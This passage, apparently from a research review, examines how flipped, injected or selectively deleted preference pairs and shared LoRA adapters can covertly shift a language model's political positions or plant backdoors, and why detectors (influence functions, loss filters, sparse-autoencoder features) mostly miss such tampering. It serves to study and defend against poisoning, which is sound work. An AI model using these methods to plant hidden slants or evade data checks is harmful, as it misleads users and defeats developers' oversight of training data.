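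Whether small adapters make tampering easier may depend on how narrow the intended change is. If a model already represents the difference between left- and right-leaning answers, even a low-rank adapter could shift its politics as a whole. Making it favour a rent cap without changing its views on policing or tax might require learning a separate direction, which a low rank could make harder. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found with Gemma-3 that LoRA does not reliably confine a change to the subject of the training data.

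Liang and colleagues' study doesn't settle the question, because its attacks either flipped labels at random or used a trigger. A closer test would be to flip only the labels on negative reviews of one director's films, then compare how often LoRA and full fine-tuning produce a model that classifies new criticism of that director as praise.

The DPO attacks by Pathmanathan and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all used LoRA, which shows that LoRA does not prevent tampering. But without matching runs of full fine-tuning, these attacks also leave open whether LoRA makes tampering easier.

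Training with small adapters may make little difference to how easy tampering is. Thinking Machines' results in reinforcement learning suggest that adapters learn honest preferences as well as full training does. If so, they probably learn tampered ones about as well, since the loss function is the same for both. To check this, researchers could run DPO on the same clean and tampered datasets with full fine-tuning and with several LoRA ranks. They would need to tune the methods until all of them ranked clean pairs equally well, and then compare the models' positions on the issue.

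### Adapters trained only on partisan data

Agiza and colleagues moved Llama-3-8B to the left or right using only a rank-16 adapter and one graphics processor. Their datasets were fully partisan, with no honest pairs to counteract the partisan ones. With 64 pairs in each batch, a full pass through the 2,800 right-leaning pairs took about 44 updates. The right-leaning pairs also moved a second model, Mistral-7B. The researchers plotted the shifts without giving exact figures, so the shifts are hard to compare with other results.

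Supervised fine-tuning on unstructured social media posts was an inefficient way to change the model's score on the Political Compass Test, but it worked when the posts were presented as answers to instructions. The training data had 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. Training on the preference pairs gave more coherent answers than training on the posts.

In one published answer, a Llama model trained on preference pairs strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a view more common on the right. But it justified this with arguments more typical of the left, citing stagnant wages and the need for a more equitable economy.

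In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tested finer distinctions. They used supervised fine-tuning, again with rank-16 adapters, to give Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B five American political positions. The data for each position included 2,093 to 6,843 questions and answers based on politicians' statements, and about 1,300 statement-ranking exercises. For comparison, they told the original models which position to adopt. The table shows the gaps between positions, with an asterisk marking those that were not statistically significant.

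| Positions compared | Test and range of scores | Gap from prompting alone | Gap after LoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive left and centre | Political Compass, −10 to 10 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Progressive left and conservative right | Political Coordinates, −100 to 100 | 4.2* | 28.5 |
| Progressive left and left-wing | Political Compass, −10 to 10 | 0.7* | 1.0* |
| Right-wing and conservative right | Political Compass, −10 to 10 | −0.4* | 1.9* |

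Training separated broad positions much better than prompting, but did not reliably separate neighbouring ones. The negative gap means the two prompted models came out in the wrong order. Also telling the trained models their position made little difference.

In a test involving legislation, however, training separated the left and right versions of the models less than prompting did. The models decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills from Congress, and the researchers turned their choices into a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right). For Llama-3, the gap between the progressive left and the conservative right was 0.76 with prompting and 0.53 after training. The gap was also smaller after training for the other two models. The bill descriptions named the sponsor's party, so a model told to act as a progressive may simply have backed Democrats. The trained models had no such instruction and still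 differed widely, but training seems to have added less than their questionnaire scores suggest.

Adapters can also teach a preference between values. For *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights on dilemmas between honesty, justice and autonomy, with 3,200 dilemmas for each pair of values. With either supervised fine-tuning or DPO, the models chose the intended value at least 98% of the time on similar dilemmas. After supervised fine-tuning, they also did so more than 90% of the time on a small set of dilemmas written by people. However, the original models chose almost at random and often picked the first option, so the training did not have to overcome an existing view. The answers were also single letters, which are easier to change than an essay.

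Partisan adapters can also be trained on larger models. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of several Flemish parties on the 27-billion-weight Gemma-3. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, in which the rejected responses either opposed the party or were noncommittal. The models also retrieved passages from their party's manifesto before answering, so their partisanship did not come from the adapters alone.

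Some of these shifts could be general drift, which Kamal and colleagues found even with parameter-efficient methods. They had expected that such small changes to the weights would not affect the models' political positions.

### How easily can a developer undo a shift?

A developer can undo tampering in a LoRA adapter simply by removing the adapter, which restores the earlier model exactly. This also removes everything else the adapter learned, so the developer has to train a new one on clean data. A developer who has merged the adapter into the model needs a saved copy of either the adapter or the earlier weights to reverse the merge.

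Someone who receives only the merged model has to train the shift away. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this for safety rather than politics in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026). They trained four models to answer harmful requests, then tried to make two of them safe again with pairs from public preference datasets. They compared four methods of supervised fine-tuning with DPO and ORPO, a preference method that also trains the model to imitate the chosen response. All six methods used adapters, so the study doesn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

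Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA made three of the four models much less safe with only 13 examples. ORPO was the most effective attack overall and the only one that worked on Gemma-2, the most resistant model. DPO was generally the best at restoring safety in Llama-3.1, though not when the damage came from supervised fine-tuning with LoRA or its compressed version, QLoRA. DPO also made the model less capable at other tasks. When Gemma-2 had resisted the harmful training, some attempts to make it safer made it less safe.

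Zhang and colleagues then alternated harmful and safe training on Llama-3.1 for five rounds, using ORPO each time. The harmful training gradually became less effective, but so did the safe training, which left the model a little less safe after each round. Because they merged each adapter before training the next, one harmful and one safe round leave a weight matrix as:

$$W'' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

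Ignoring scaling factors, the second adapter would cancel the first exactly if $B_2A_2$ equalled $-B_1A_1$. But training only rewards better answers on the training prompts, so part of the first adapter's change can remain and affect other prompts.

For a political position, the choice of those prompts could matter even more. In the safety experiment, 950 pairs covering 19 kinds of harm worked better than 500 pairs covering ten. A developer trying to reverse a shift on rent control would probably need pairs about rent control, because general preference data might leave the shift in place. They would also have to decide what position the model should end up with. That goal is less clear than refusing harmful requests, because the tampered model contains no record of how it used to answer questions about rent control.

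Backdoors can be especially hard to remove with LoRA. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) applied LoRA fine-tuning to backdoored classification models, and the triggers typically still worked almost every time. This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' results, because a low rank can make a backdoor harder both to learn and to remove. A position the model expresses without a trigger should be easier to reverse, because training on honest pairs about the issue directly counters it. The learned preference for one company over another, for example, mostly disappeared after clean supervised training.

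Agarwal and Choudhury reversed a preference without retraining on the opposite one. They subtracted the original weights from the trained ones to isolate what training had changed. Simply reversing that change produced gibberish, because it also reversed what the model had learned about following instructions. They estimated the instruction-following part from two other models trained on opposite preferences, kept it, and reversed only the rest:

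$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \gamma_1\,\Delta_{\text{instructions}} - \gamma_2\,\Delta_{\text{preference}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, each $\Delta$ is a change in the weights, and the researchers chose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ by testing different values. The larger model kept at least 97% of the accuracy that LoRA training achieved, except on one task in Hindi. The method needs the original weights, so any developer able to use it could also go back to the original model. It may be more useful to an attacker, who could turn an adapter that favours one side into one that favours the other.

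### Adapters from other people

A developer can also introduce a political slant without handling any preference data, by downloading an adapter that someone else trained. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public sites such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that users often merge them into their models after only a quick check. The paper shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in such adapters. It did not test political positions, but the partisan experiments suggest that an adapter offered for an ordinary task could carry a political slant. The person who downloads it may receive only the weights, with no preference pairs to inspect, but can look for a slant by asking the model the same political questions with and without the adapter.

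## Does a shift on one issue spread to others?

An attacker who flips preference labels on answers about rent control may also change what the model writes about policing or climate policy. In supervised fine-tuning, training on 200 answers about economics shifted the positions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 almost as much on other political subjects as on economics. Nobody appears to have run the same test with preference pairs. Preference pairs can also pass on traits that no reader would find in the text, but the evidence for this is mostly about favourite animals rather than opinions.

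### From economics to criminal justice

The GPT-4.1 result comes from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. The researchers took 200 economics questions and prepared a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each, all in dry academic prose. On taxation, for example, the right-leaning answer warns that taxing capital distorts investment, and the left-leaning one stresses that wealth is concentrated at the top. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked each copy about ten other subjects. GPT-4.1 also scored the responses, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows the change in score from the original model, and negative numbers are shifts to the right.

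| Subject | Trained on right-leaning answers | Trained on left-leaning answers | Trained on balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | −0.23 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
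| Average of the ten untrained subjects | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |

The average shift on untrained subjects was at least 70% of the shift on economics, and criminal justice moved further right than economics. Both partisan models shifted significantly on all ten subjects. The balanced answers also moved the model slightly to the right, so the balanced model is the fairer baseline. The right-trained model ended up about 0.15 to its right, and the left-trained model about 0.25 to its left.

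As a null control, the researchers asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and the scores barely changed. But the shift did spread to questions about physical direction. When asked which way to turn at a fork, the original model chose "right" 45% of the time, the right-trained model 49% and the left-trained model 36%. Choices between east and west did not change, so part of what the models learned may be an association with the words "left" and "right".

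The main result does not depend on the judge. On multiple-choice questions, the left-trained model picked the left-leaning option 84% of the time and the right-trained model picked it 23% of the time. The researchers also used 1,506 American survey questions to measure whether each model answered more like Democrats or Republicans. These results suggest that a shift can spread to many subjects but barely affect others. The left- and right-trained models differed on this measure by 0.24 on a survey about guns but by only 0.01 on one about race.

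### Data that hardly looks political

Other datasets with less obviously political content had similar effects. One had 100 questions about music, with answers written as someone who prefers country to hip-hop and dislikes "filthy" lyrics. Training on it moved GPT-4.1 to the right by 0.30 on criminal justice and 0.31 on the environment. Another had 50 pieces of workplace advice, such as a warning that full-time office attendance puts an unfair burden on carers and disabled employees. It moved the model left by 0.15 on average across the ten subjects. Answers to 62 practical business questions moved it 0.14 to the right or 0.13 to the left, depending on the slant of the answers.

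The model seems to infer what kind of person would write the answers it is trained on, and then to answer other questions as that person would. Training on the opinions of a snobbish classical music lover moved the model to the right on personal relationships but slightly to the left on the environment, which fits the views of a type of person better than the platform of a political party.

The food safety experiment used a different scale, from scientific to credulous. One of its datasets had 100 accurate answers written in the tone of a wellness magazine. After training on these, the model became much more credulous about health (+0.49) and pushed back less against users with dangerous delusions. But its score on the hobby questions also rose, by 0.27, so some of the change was probably in writing style. This makes the result weaker evidence that beliefs spread.

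The researchers repeated the work on the 12-billion-weight Gemma-3, using LoRA and 400 test prompts. The left-leaning economics answers moved it left by 0.09, and the right-leaning ones moved it right by 0.04. The balanced answers also moved it right, by 0.06, so the judged scores show no separate effect from the right-leaning content. The multiple-choice results do suggest one, since the right-trained model picked the left-leaning option 21% of the time, against 32% for the balanced model. Raising the adapter's rank from 32 to 64 increased the spread in both directions.

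### Would preference training spread a shift in the same way?

All of these models learned by imitating example answers. The log-linear model that Yang and colleagues used to analyse DPO shows what would have to hold for preference pairs to have a similar effect. Let $v$ be the difference in features between the two responses in a rent control pair, and $u$ the same difference for a pair about policing. One training step on the rent control pair changes the model's lead on the policing pair by:

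$$\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-z)\,(u\cdot v)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step and $z$ is the current lead on the rent control pair. The lead on policing changes only if $u\cdot v$ is not zero, so the model must represent the two disputes with some of the same features. The GPT-4.1 results suggest that large models do. Fulay and colleagues' reward models favoured left-leaning statements after training on non-political facts, which also suggests shared features.

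In a preference pair, unlike an example answer, whatever the two responses have in common cancels out of $v$. If both answers about rent control have the same neutral voice, the pair conveys a political side but not a character. Character seems to affect how far a shift spreads. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in an ordinary chatbot's tone, keeping the content, the average spread fell from 0.20 to 0.13 on the right and from 0.19 to 0.16 on the left. Label flips might therefore spread less than injected answers written by an attacker with a recognisable style.

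The spread also weakens when the dataset includes other material. When the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal number of answers about programming and everyday tasks, the leftward spread halved, and the rightward spread fell to 0.02 and remained significant on only two of the ten subjects. The economics answers were still half of that mix, whereas the 66 flips in the rent control example are 0.15% of the data. A real dataset would also contain untampered pairs about policing and the environment, which would directly counteract any spread to those issues.

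Finally, the preference has to change the answers the model writes, and in Wu and colleagues' DPO experiment it mostly didn't. Under PPO, Rando and Tramèr's attack on prompts about murder had limited effect on other harmful topics. Although that attack used a trigger, its result is a reason to expect less spread from preference training than was seen in GPT-4.1. A direct test would be to tamper with the pairs on one issue, keep the honest pairs on nine others, and measure the model's positions on all ten.

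### Traits hidden in the labels

An AI judge can pass on a preference through its labels on unrelated text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model write five continuations for each list of numbers. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. The researchers marked the continuation whose probability rose most under that instruction as chosen and the one whose probability rose least as rejected. They then trained the first model on these pairs with DPO.

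The next table shows how often the trained model gave the animal a higher probability than a control model did, across 50 multiple-choice questions. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

| Animal | Judge's labels | All labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

The text was the same in both columns, so for cats and lions the labels alone determined whether the model came to like the animal more or less. Pandas did not show this pattern. The method also requires access to the judge's internal probabilities. When the judge instead compared two continuations and stated its choice, as AI judges normally do, the effect was in the wrong direction for all three animals. A judge already trained to love the animal did better for lions, but not for cats.

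Someone can create a hidden effect by deleting pairs, without changing any text or label. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) scored the pairs in ordinary preference datasets by how well each agreed with an instruction, such as to love owls or to answer in Spanish, and kept the highest-scoring ones. Models trained on these subsets took on the trait, and even answered in Spanish when the training data contained no Spanish. The same subset worked on models from different families. Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes that the experiments removed pairs directly related to the trait.

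Weak pushes in the same direction add up, as they do with label flips that favour the same side, while unrelated pushes largely cancel. Suppose each selected pair pushes the model 0.05 units towards the trait and 1 unit in a random direction. After 100 pairs, the total push towards the trait is 5 and the random part is typically about 10. After 10,000 pairs, the totals are 500 and about 100. Selecting pairs is therefore another way to tamper with preference data, besides flipping labels and injecting pairs. It suits anyone who publishes a "cleaned" copy of a public dataset, because every remaining pair is genuine.

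Settings that should restrain a model can make it learn hidden signals more strongly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained with DPO on pairs selected to favour owls. The model barely learned the preference when beta, which should restrain it more as it rises, was 0.02, and learned it more strongly at 0.16 than at 0.04. Pathmanathan and colleagues found the opposite with openly harmful pairs, where lowering beta strengthened their attack. Models trained with low-rank adapters also learned the owl preference more strongly than fully fine-tuned ones. In a supervised test with number lists, a model with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned model.

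Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple changes, and that learning a general liking for cats is simpler than memorising thousands of lists. Their figures are close to a worst case, because they report each model's results at the learning rate that produced the strongest effect.

### Do annotators pass on their own views?

If a judge's labels can pass on a love of lions to a model, human annotators' labels might pass on their politics. An informal experiment tested this by training four copies of a Qwen model using DPO with LoRA. Each copy was trained on about 600 preference pairs from neutral conversations, based on ratings from people in one country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). The experimenters then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of the public in each country.

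The models did not reliably match the opinions of their own annotators' country. The American and British models were slightly closer to their own publics than to the others, and the Chilean and Mexican models were slightly further away, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The annotators did slightly affect the models' style. The American model used more colons and the British model used more question marks, though a classifier could tell their answers apart only 53% of the time.

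This is the most direct test of whether neutral preference data can transmit opinions, and it found no effect. But the test is weak, because it used a model with only half a billion weights and only 600 preference pairs. Feng and colleagues found that hidden preferences grew much stronger as they added new examples. This test also grouped annotators by country, and people in one country disagree about most political questions, so their ratings may not share a consistent political signal.

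### Full opinions are harder to pass on than favourites

Supporting a rent cap is a more complicated position than liking owls. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tried to pass on eight full statements, including "I hate immigrants" and a claim that the government secretly controls everything. The standard method gives a "teacher" model an instruction that creates the bias, has it write lists of numbers, and trains a "student" model to imitate them. This method failed to pass on the full statements, and even for animal preferences it worked clearly on only one of the four models.

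They had more success when they gave the teacher its bias through steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity. The student then assigned the full statements a higher, but still low, probability. Results also varied between runs.

This failure may not apply to ordinary political positions. The eight statements were harmful or false, so the students' safety training would have worked against adopting them, whereas a chat model already argues both sides of rent control. The instructions also differed. Teachers in the animal tests were told to love the animal, while those in the statement tests were told to answer every question with the statement. The second instruction describes a verbal habit more than a belief, which could make it harder to pass on.

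A failed transfer does not prove that the data is harmless. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher model's favourite animal from number lists that had no visible effect on the student model. When they changed how the student trained, some students that had shown no effect picked up the preference.

The hidden-signal experiments closest to politics also tested favourites. Feng and colleagues passed on a liking for Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or Catholicism through ordinary-looking answers that did not mention them. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports similar results for leaders, places and religions in three models, though the training text kept faint associations with the target. Both studies used supervised training. A model that names Reagan as its favourite president may still answer questions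 about taxes as it did before.

### Spread can expose an attacker or hide one

An attacker who wants to shift a model's position on one issue would probably prefer to leave its other positions unchanged. Suppose tampering raises support for a rent cap by 18 points and positions on other issues move three-quarters as far, or 13.5 points. A tester with 200 independent prompts about any one of those other issues could detect the change without knowing that rent control was the target. The spread can also be more conspicuous than the original shift. After training on right-leaning economics, GPT-4.1 gave extreme answers to 28% of simple questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", up from none before.

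Spread also complicates using unrelated issues as a control. Subtracting their 13.5-point shift as general drift would leave only 4.5 points for rent control and make a successful attack look minor. Comparing the tampered model with a copy trained on clean data avoids this problem.

Attackers may also shift a model towards a position they didn't intend. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, training on data that favoured Stalin sometimes gave the model a preference for Lenin. Someone trying to make a model support a rent cap could similarly end up with one that favours public housing or sounds more left-wing in general.

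The greater worry for a developer is data that shifts political positions without having any political content. Workplace advice and opinions about country music would pass most searches for political keywords, and a company could train on them without anyone intending a slant. So far, researchers have shown this effect on opinions only in supervised fine-tuning. With preference pairs, they have shown hidden transfer of favourite animals, languages and personas, but not of policy positions.

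## Can tampered pairs be found by inspecting the data?

A developer who inspects preference pairs on a contested issue one at a time is unlikely to identify the tampered ones. Researchers have tested detectors on labels flipped to favour long, flattering or harmful answers, but apparently never on labels flipped to favour a political position. The most accurate detector does moderately well, and only if the developer already has some trusted pairs. Tampering on a scale that could shift a model's position may be easier to see in the totals, for example if annotators start choosing answers that favour one side of an issue far more often than before.

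### Why a flipped label looks honest

In the rent control example, 66 flips among the 220 issue pairs left each side with 110 wins. Of the 110 pairs that the cap now wins, an attacker flipped 66, and the other 44 record what an honest annotator thought. Both kinds have a sensible question, two sensible answers and a label that a reasonable person could have given. A reviewer who calls all 110 tampered will be right 60% of the time. If they also delete all 110, every remaining pair will oppose the cap, and the model will learn a more one-sided position than the honest data taught.

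Honest labeling mistakes make tampered pairs harder to find, even where there is a right answer. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rechecked 100 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and judged 13 of the labels wrong and 18 of the pairs too close to call. At that rate, a 44,000-pair dataset would contain about 5,700 honest mistakes, or about 87 for each of the attacker's 66 flips. A tool that finds wrong labels would therefore mostly find honest mistakes.

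### Unusual text

Injected pairs contain new text, which might differ from the rest of the dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues compared their injected answers with the original chosen answers by meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), and by shared sequences of words. The answers were very similar on both measures because the injected ones were reworked versions of the originals. The researchers concluded that anomaly detection and clustering could not easily filter out the injected pairs, but they did not test a filter.

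Some of their other figures suggest that the injected pairs differed in ways a filter might have detected. On the Stanford data, the overall distribution of words differed about three times as much between injected and original chosen answers as between original chosen and rejected ones (0.319 against 0.108). On HH-RLHF, it differed nearly twice as much. The injected answer was also longer than the original in 77% of the HH-RLHF pairs. All 2,000 pairs injected there mentioned the same name, such as Pfizer, so a simple count of names would probably have exposed the attack.

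These texts are the most political in any of the detection work, since the names included Planned Parenthood, Refugees and Antifa. But an attack on a position doesn't need an unusual name. Injected answers about rent control would use the same words as genuine ones, and label flips don't change the text at all, so comparing texts can't detect the flips.

Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the data for the reward model and for supervised fine-tuning from different sources, so that an attacker who reached only one source would have less effect. This precaution doesn't depend on detecting tampered pairs.

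### Unusual embeddings, gradients and losses

Pathmanathan and colleagues took several detectors that had worked on image classifiers and tested them on their own triggered attacks, which tampered with 5% of the pairs.

The spectral method takes the embeddings from the model's last layer, finds the direction in which they vary most, and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. In an image classifier, a trigger predicts the label so strongly that the tampered images end up far out in that direction. In the language models, the tampered pairs stayed mixed in with the clean ones, even though the backdoor worked.

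Gradient clustering groups pairs by the direction in which each one changes the model's weights, on the theory that tampered pairs change them in an unusual direction and so form small groups of their own. The researchers divided the pairs into five and then ten clusters at several points in training. The only clusters made up mainly of tampered pairs contained one to five pairs each, out of more than 2,000.

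The third idea is that wrong labels are hard for a model to learn, so they should have a high loss. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the tampered ones, however the attacker had chosen them. Removing pairs with the *lowest* loss caught 60% of the tampered pairs when the attacker had selected them by DPO score, perhaps because the trigger made those pairs unusually easy to learn. If this filter also removed 10% of the data, about 30% of the pairs it removed were tampered. It largely missed pairs that the attacker had chosen at random or by their gradients.

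If the tampered pairs contained no trigger, these methods would have even less to detect, because the embedding of a flipped rent control pair would be indistinguishable from that of an honest one.

### Reward-model confidence

Another approach is to train a reward model on the suspect data and then look for labels to which the model assigns a low probability. Researchers usually score such detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a random tampered pair a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

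Min and colleagues tested two detectors based on the reward model's confidence, and both had an AUC of about 0.6. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports similar results for an attack on image generators, with AUCs of 0.657 and 0.670 for detectors based on reward scores. These detectors caught at most 8.6% of the tampered pairs when set to flag 5% of clean ones. Another detector in the same tests did worse than chance.

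The reward model's confidence can't help identify flipped labels in a simple version of the rent control example, where all 220 pairs compare much the same two answers. After the 66 flips, the reward model scores both answers equally, so it gives every label a probability of 50%, whether honest or flipped. A reward model trained before the attack would do slightly better, because it would give a low probability to labels in favour of the cap, but this would include the 44 honest ones.

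### Influence on trusted pairs

The best results so far come from influence functions, which estimate how giving a training pair slightly more weight would change the model's performance on a separate set of trusted pairs. Min and colleagues use this formula:

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

$\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training pair $i$, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted pairs. $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves, which determines how far the model's parameters move when one pair's weight in the loss changes. A positive score means the pair makes the reward model worse on the trusted set, so its label is suspicious.

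Calculating $H^{-1}$ exactly is impractical for a large model, so the researchers approximated it and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Scoring 100,000 pairs then took about 11 hours, compared with 29 for an earlier method.

The detector was tested on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. One experiment flipped 6.56% of the labels (about 980) to favour longer answers, and another flipped 4.17% (about 630) to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user. The flips used no trigger. The trusted set for length had 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was also short, and the one for sycophancy had 171 pairs in which the better answer was objective.

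Influence functions had an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Two detectors based on each pair's distance from the trusted pairs and two based on confidence all scored about 0.6. Influence functions also beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were asked to pick the more helpful response. Those models are old, and a current one would probably judge helpfulness better. On a political topic such as rent control, though, a mismatch between a language model's choice and the label may only reflect the model's own political lean.

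The method also worked on the original labels. Of the 100 pairs it ranked as most harmful to the trusted set for length, people judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in the random sample. They judged 38 of the 100 to be correctly labelled.

As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the trusted pairs came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.620, barely above that of the simpler detectors.

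On a contested issue, the developer also has to decide what a trusted set should contain. Someone checking for a bias towards length can collect good short answers, and few people would object. A trusted set about rent control has to favour some mix of answers, and the detector then treats that mix as correct.

In the simple version of the example, the scores depend on the balance of opinion in the trusted pairs. If 80% of those pairs oppose the cap, as the honest annotators did, all 110 labels in favour of it get the same positive score, including the 44 honest ones. If the developer decides that a fair set should be evenly split, the trusted pairs cancel out, every score is zero, and the detector flags none of the tampered data. Real pairs vary more, so a real detector might separate some of them, but it would still measure distance from the position the developer chose.

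### Features inside the reward model

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features correspond to ideas that a person can recognise. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used one with 16,384 features to study reward models trained on about 102,000 pairs concerning safety. They looked for features that were much more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety. This left 32 features, which they used to score every pair:

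$$\text{score} = \frac{\Phi(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Phi(y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

$\Phi$ is the total activity of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones, and $|y|$ is the length of the response. A pair gets a low score if the rejected response looks safer than the chosen one. The researchers cleaned the data by removing the lowest-scoring pairs and attacked it by flipping the labels of the highest-scoring ones. The table shows the safety scores of reward models trained on the altered data, along with results for pairs selected at random or by the gap in reward between the two responses.

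| Change to the data | Model with 1 billion weights | Model with 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| Remove 4%, at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Remove 4%, by reward gap | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Remove 4%, by safety features | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| Flip 5%, at random | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| Flip 5%, by reward gap | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| Flip 5%, by safety features | 71.8 | 75.1 |

The gains from cleaning are small and much less clear than the damage from selective flips. Flipping 0.5% of the labels at random should lower the score if it has any effect, but it happened to raise the smaller model's score by 0.9 points. An improvement of 1.9 points from cleaning is therefore only modest evidence that the method works.

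Shi and colleagues did not test whether the cleaning method finds planted flips. In principle, it should find the flips from their own attack well, because flipping a label reverses the sign of the pair's score, so the highest-scoring pairs would become the lowest-scoring. But the features would come from a reward model trained on the flipped labels, which might make the flips harder to find.

A political version would need features for the two sides of an issue. These could help a developer count the answers that support a rent cap and those that oppose it, but they could not show which labels were wrong. Deleting the lowest-scoring pairs would just remove pairs in which one side's answer was preferred.

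*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders, but to detect input changes that reverse a finished reward model's preference without changing the meaning. One of its test models had a deliberate backdoor. The method could reveal a problem in a reward model, but it does not identify the training pairs responsible.

### Tampering that leaves every label correct

Some tampered pairs have correct labels, so checking the labels won't reveal them. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. In one experiment, each tampered pair had a photograph of Joe Biden, a chosen response correctly naming him and a rejected response naming Donald Trump. The attackers changed only the photograph's pixels, by too little for a person to notice, so that training on the correct answer would move the model's weights toward calling Trump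 "Biden".

Tampering with 2% of the preference data, about 250 pairs, made a small Qwen model trained with DPO identify Trump as Biden in 80% of new, unaltered photographs. A similar attack made it call red traffic lights green 98% of the time. The model still recognised Biden and green lights about as well as before.

Jian and Yang tested three filters designed to detect images unlike the rest. Deleting 10% of the images at random would, on average, remove 10% of the tampered ones. The best filter removed 13%. The other two removed less than 1%, so they scored the tampered images as more typical than the clean ones. These tests used the pictures of traffic lights and cars, not the politicians, and even naming a politician is a factual task rather than a political position.

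This attack relies on invisible changes to pixels, so it doesn't carry over directly to text about rent control. The nearest equivalent is the method of Aden-Ali and colleagues, who gave models hidden preferences by choosing which genuine pairs to keep. Jian and Yang also say that people can spot flipped labels by inspecting the data. An inspector can see that a photograph of Biden labelled "Trump" is wrong, but can't spot a flipped label that ranks one respectable view on rents above another.

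### Why most flags are false

When only 66 of 44,000 pairs have been tampered with, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. A detector that catches 80% of tampered pairs and wrongly flags 5% of untampered ones would catch 53 of the 66, but it would also flag about 2,200 of the 43,934 untampered pairs, so only 2.4% of its flags would be right. If the developer knows which issue to check and runs the detector only on the 220 pairs about rent control, which include all 66 tampered pairs, 87% of its flags would be right.

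| Pairs checked | Tampered pairs flagged | Honest pairs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 44,000 | 53 | 2,197 | 2.4% |
| The 220 about rent control | 53 | 8 | 87% |
| The same 220, if honest labels for the cap look as suspicious as flipped ones | 53 | 41 | 56% |

The last row is more realistic for a contested issue. It assumes the detector can't distinguish the 44 honest labels in favour of the cap from the 66 flipped ones, so it flags 80% of both.

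These figures also overstate the detector's performance. The best result, from influence functions, was an AUC of 0.80. If the scores of honest and tampered pairs follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with that AUC catches only about a third of the tampered pairs, not 80%, when it wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. On the full dataset, only about 1% of the pairs it flagged would be tampered ones.

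A developer who doesn't know which issue is under attack can still get some evidence by counting the flags for each issue instead of reading them. If the detector in the table flags honest labels on both sides at the same rate, an untouched issue with 220 pairs would get about 11 flags, while rent control would get 61. Under the assumptions of the last row, rent control would get 94. But an untouched issue would also get 94 if honest annotators had split evenly on it and the detector treated one side's labels as suspicious. To tell these two cases apart, the developer needs to know how people labelled the issue before.

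Trim-K, the training method that deletes the highest-impact pairs, is meant to limit the damage without finding the flips. In tests on three datasets, Yang and colleagues found that versions of it with an added penalty on the weights beat ordinary DPO when the attacker had flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. At lower rates, deleting untampered pairs and penalizing the weights could do more harm than the attack. The 66 flips are 0.15% of the data, far below the rates at which these versions helped.

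### Patterns across many pairs

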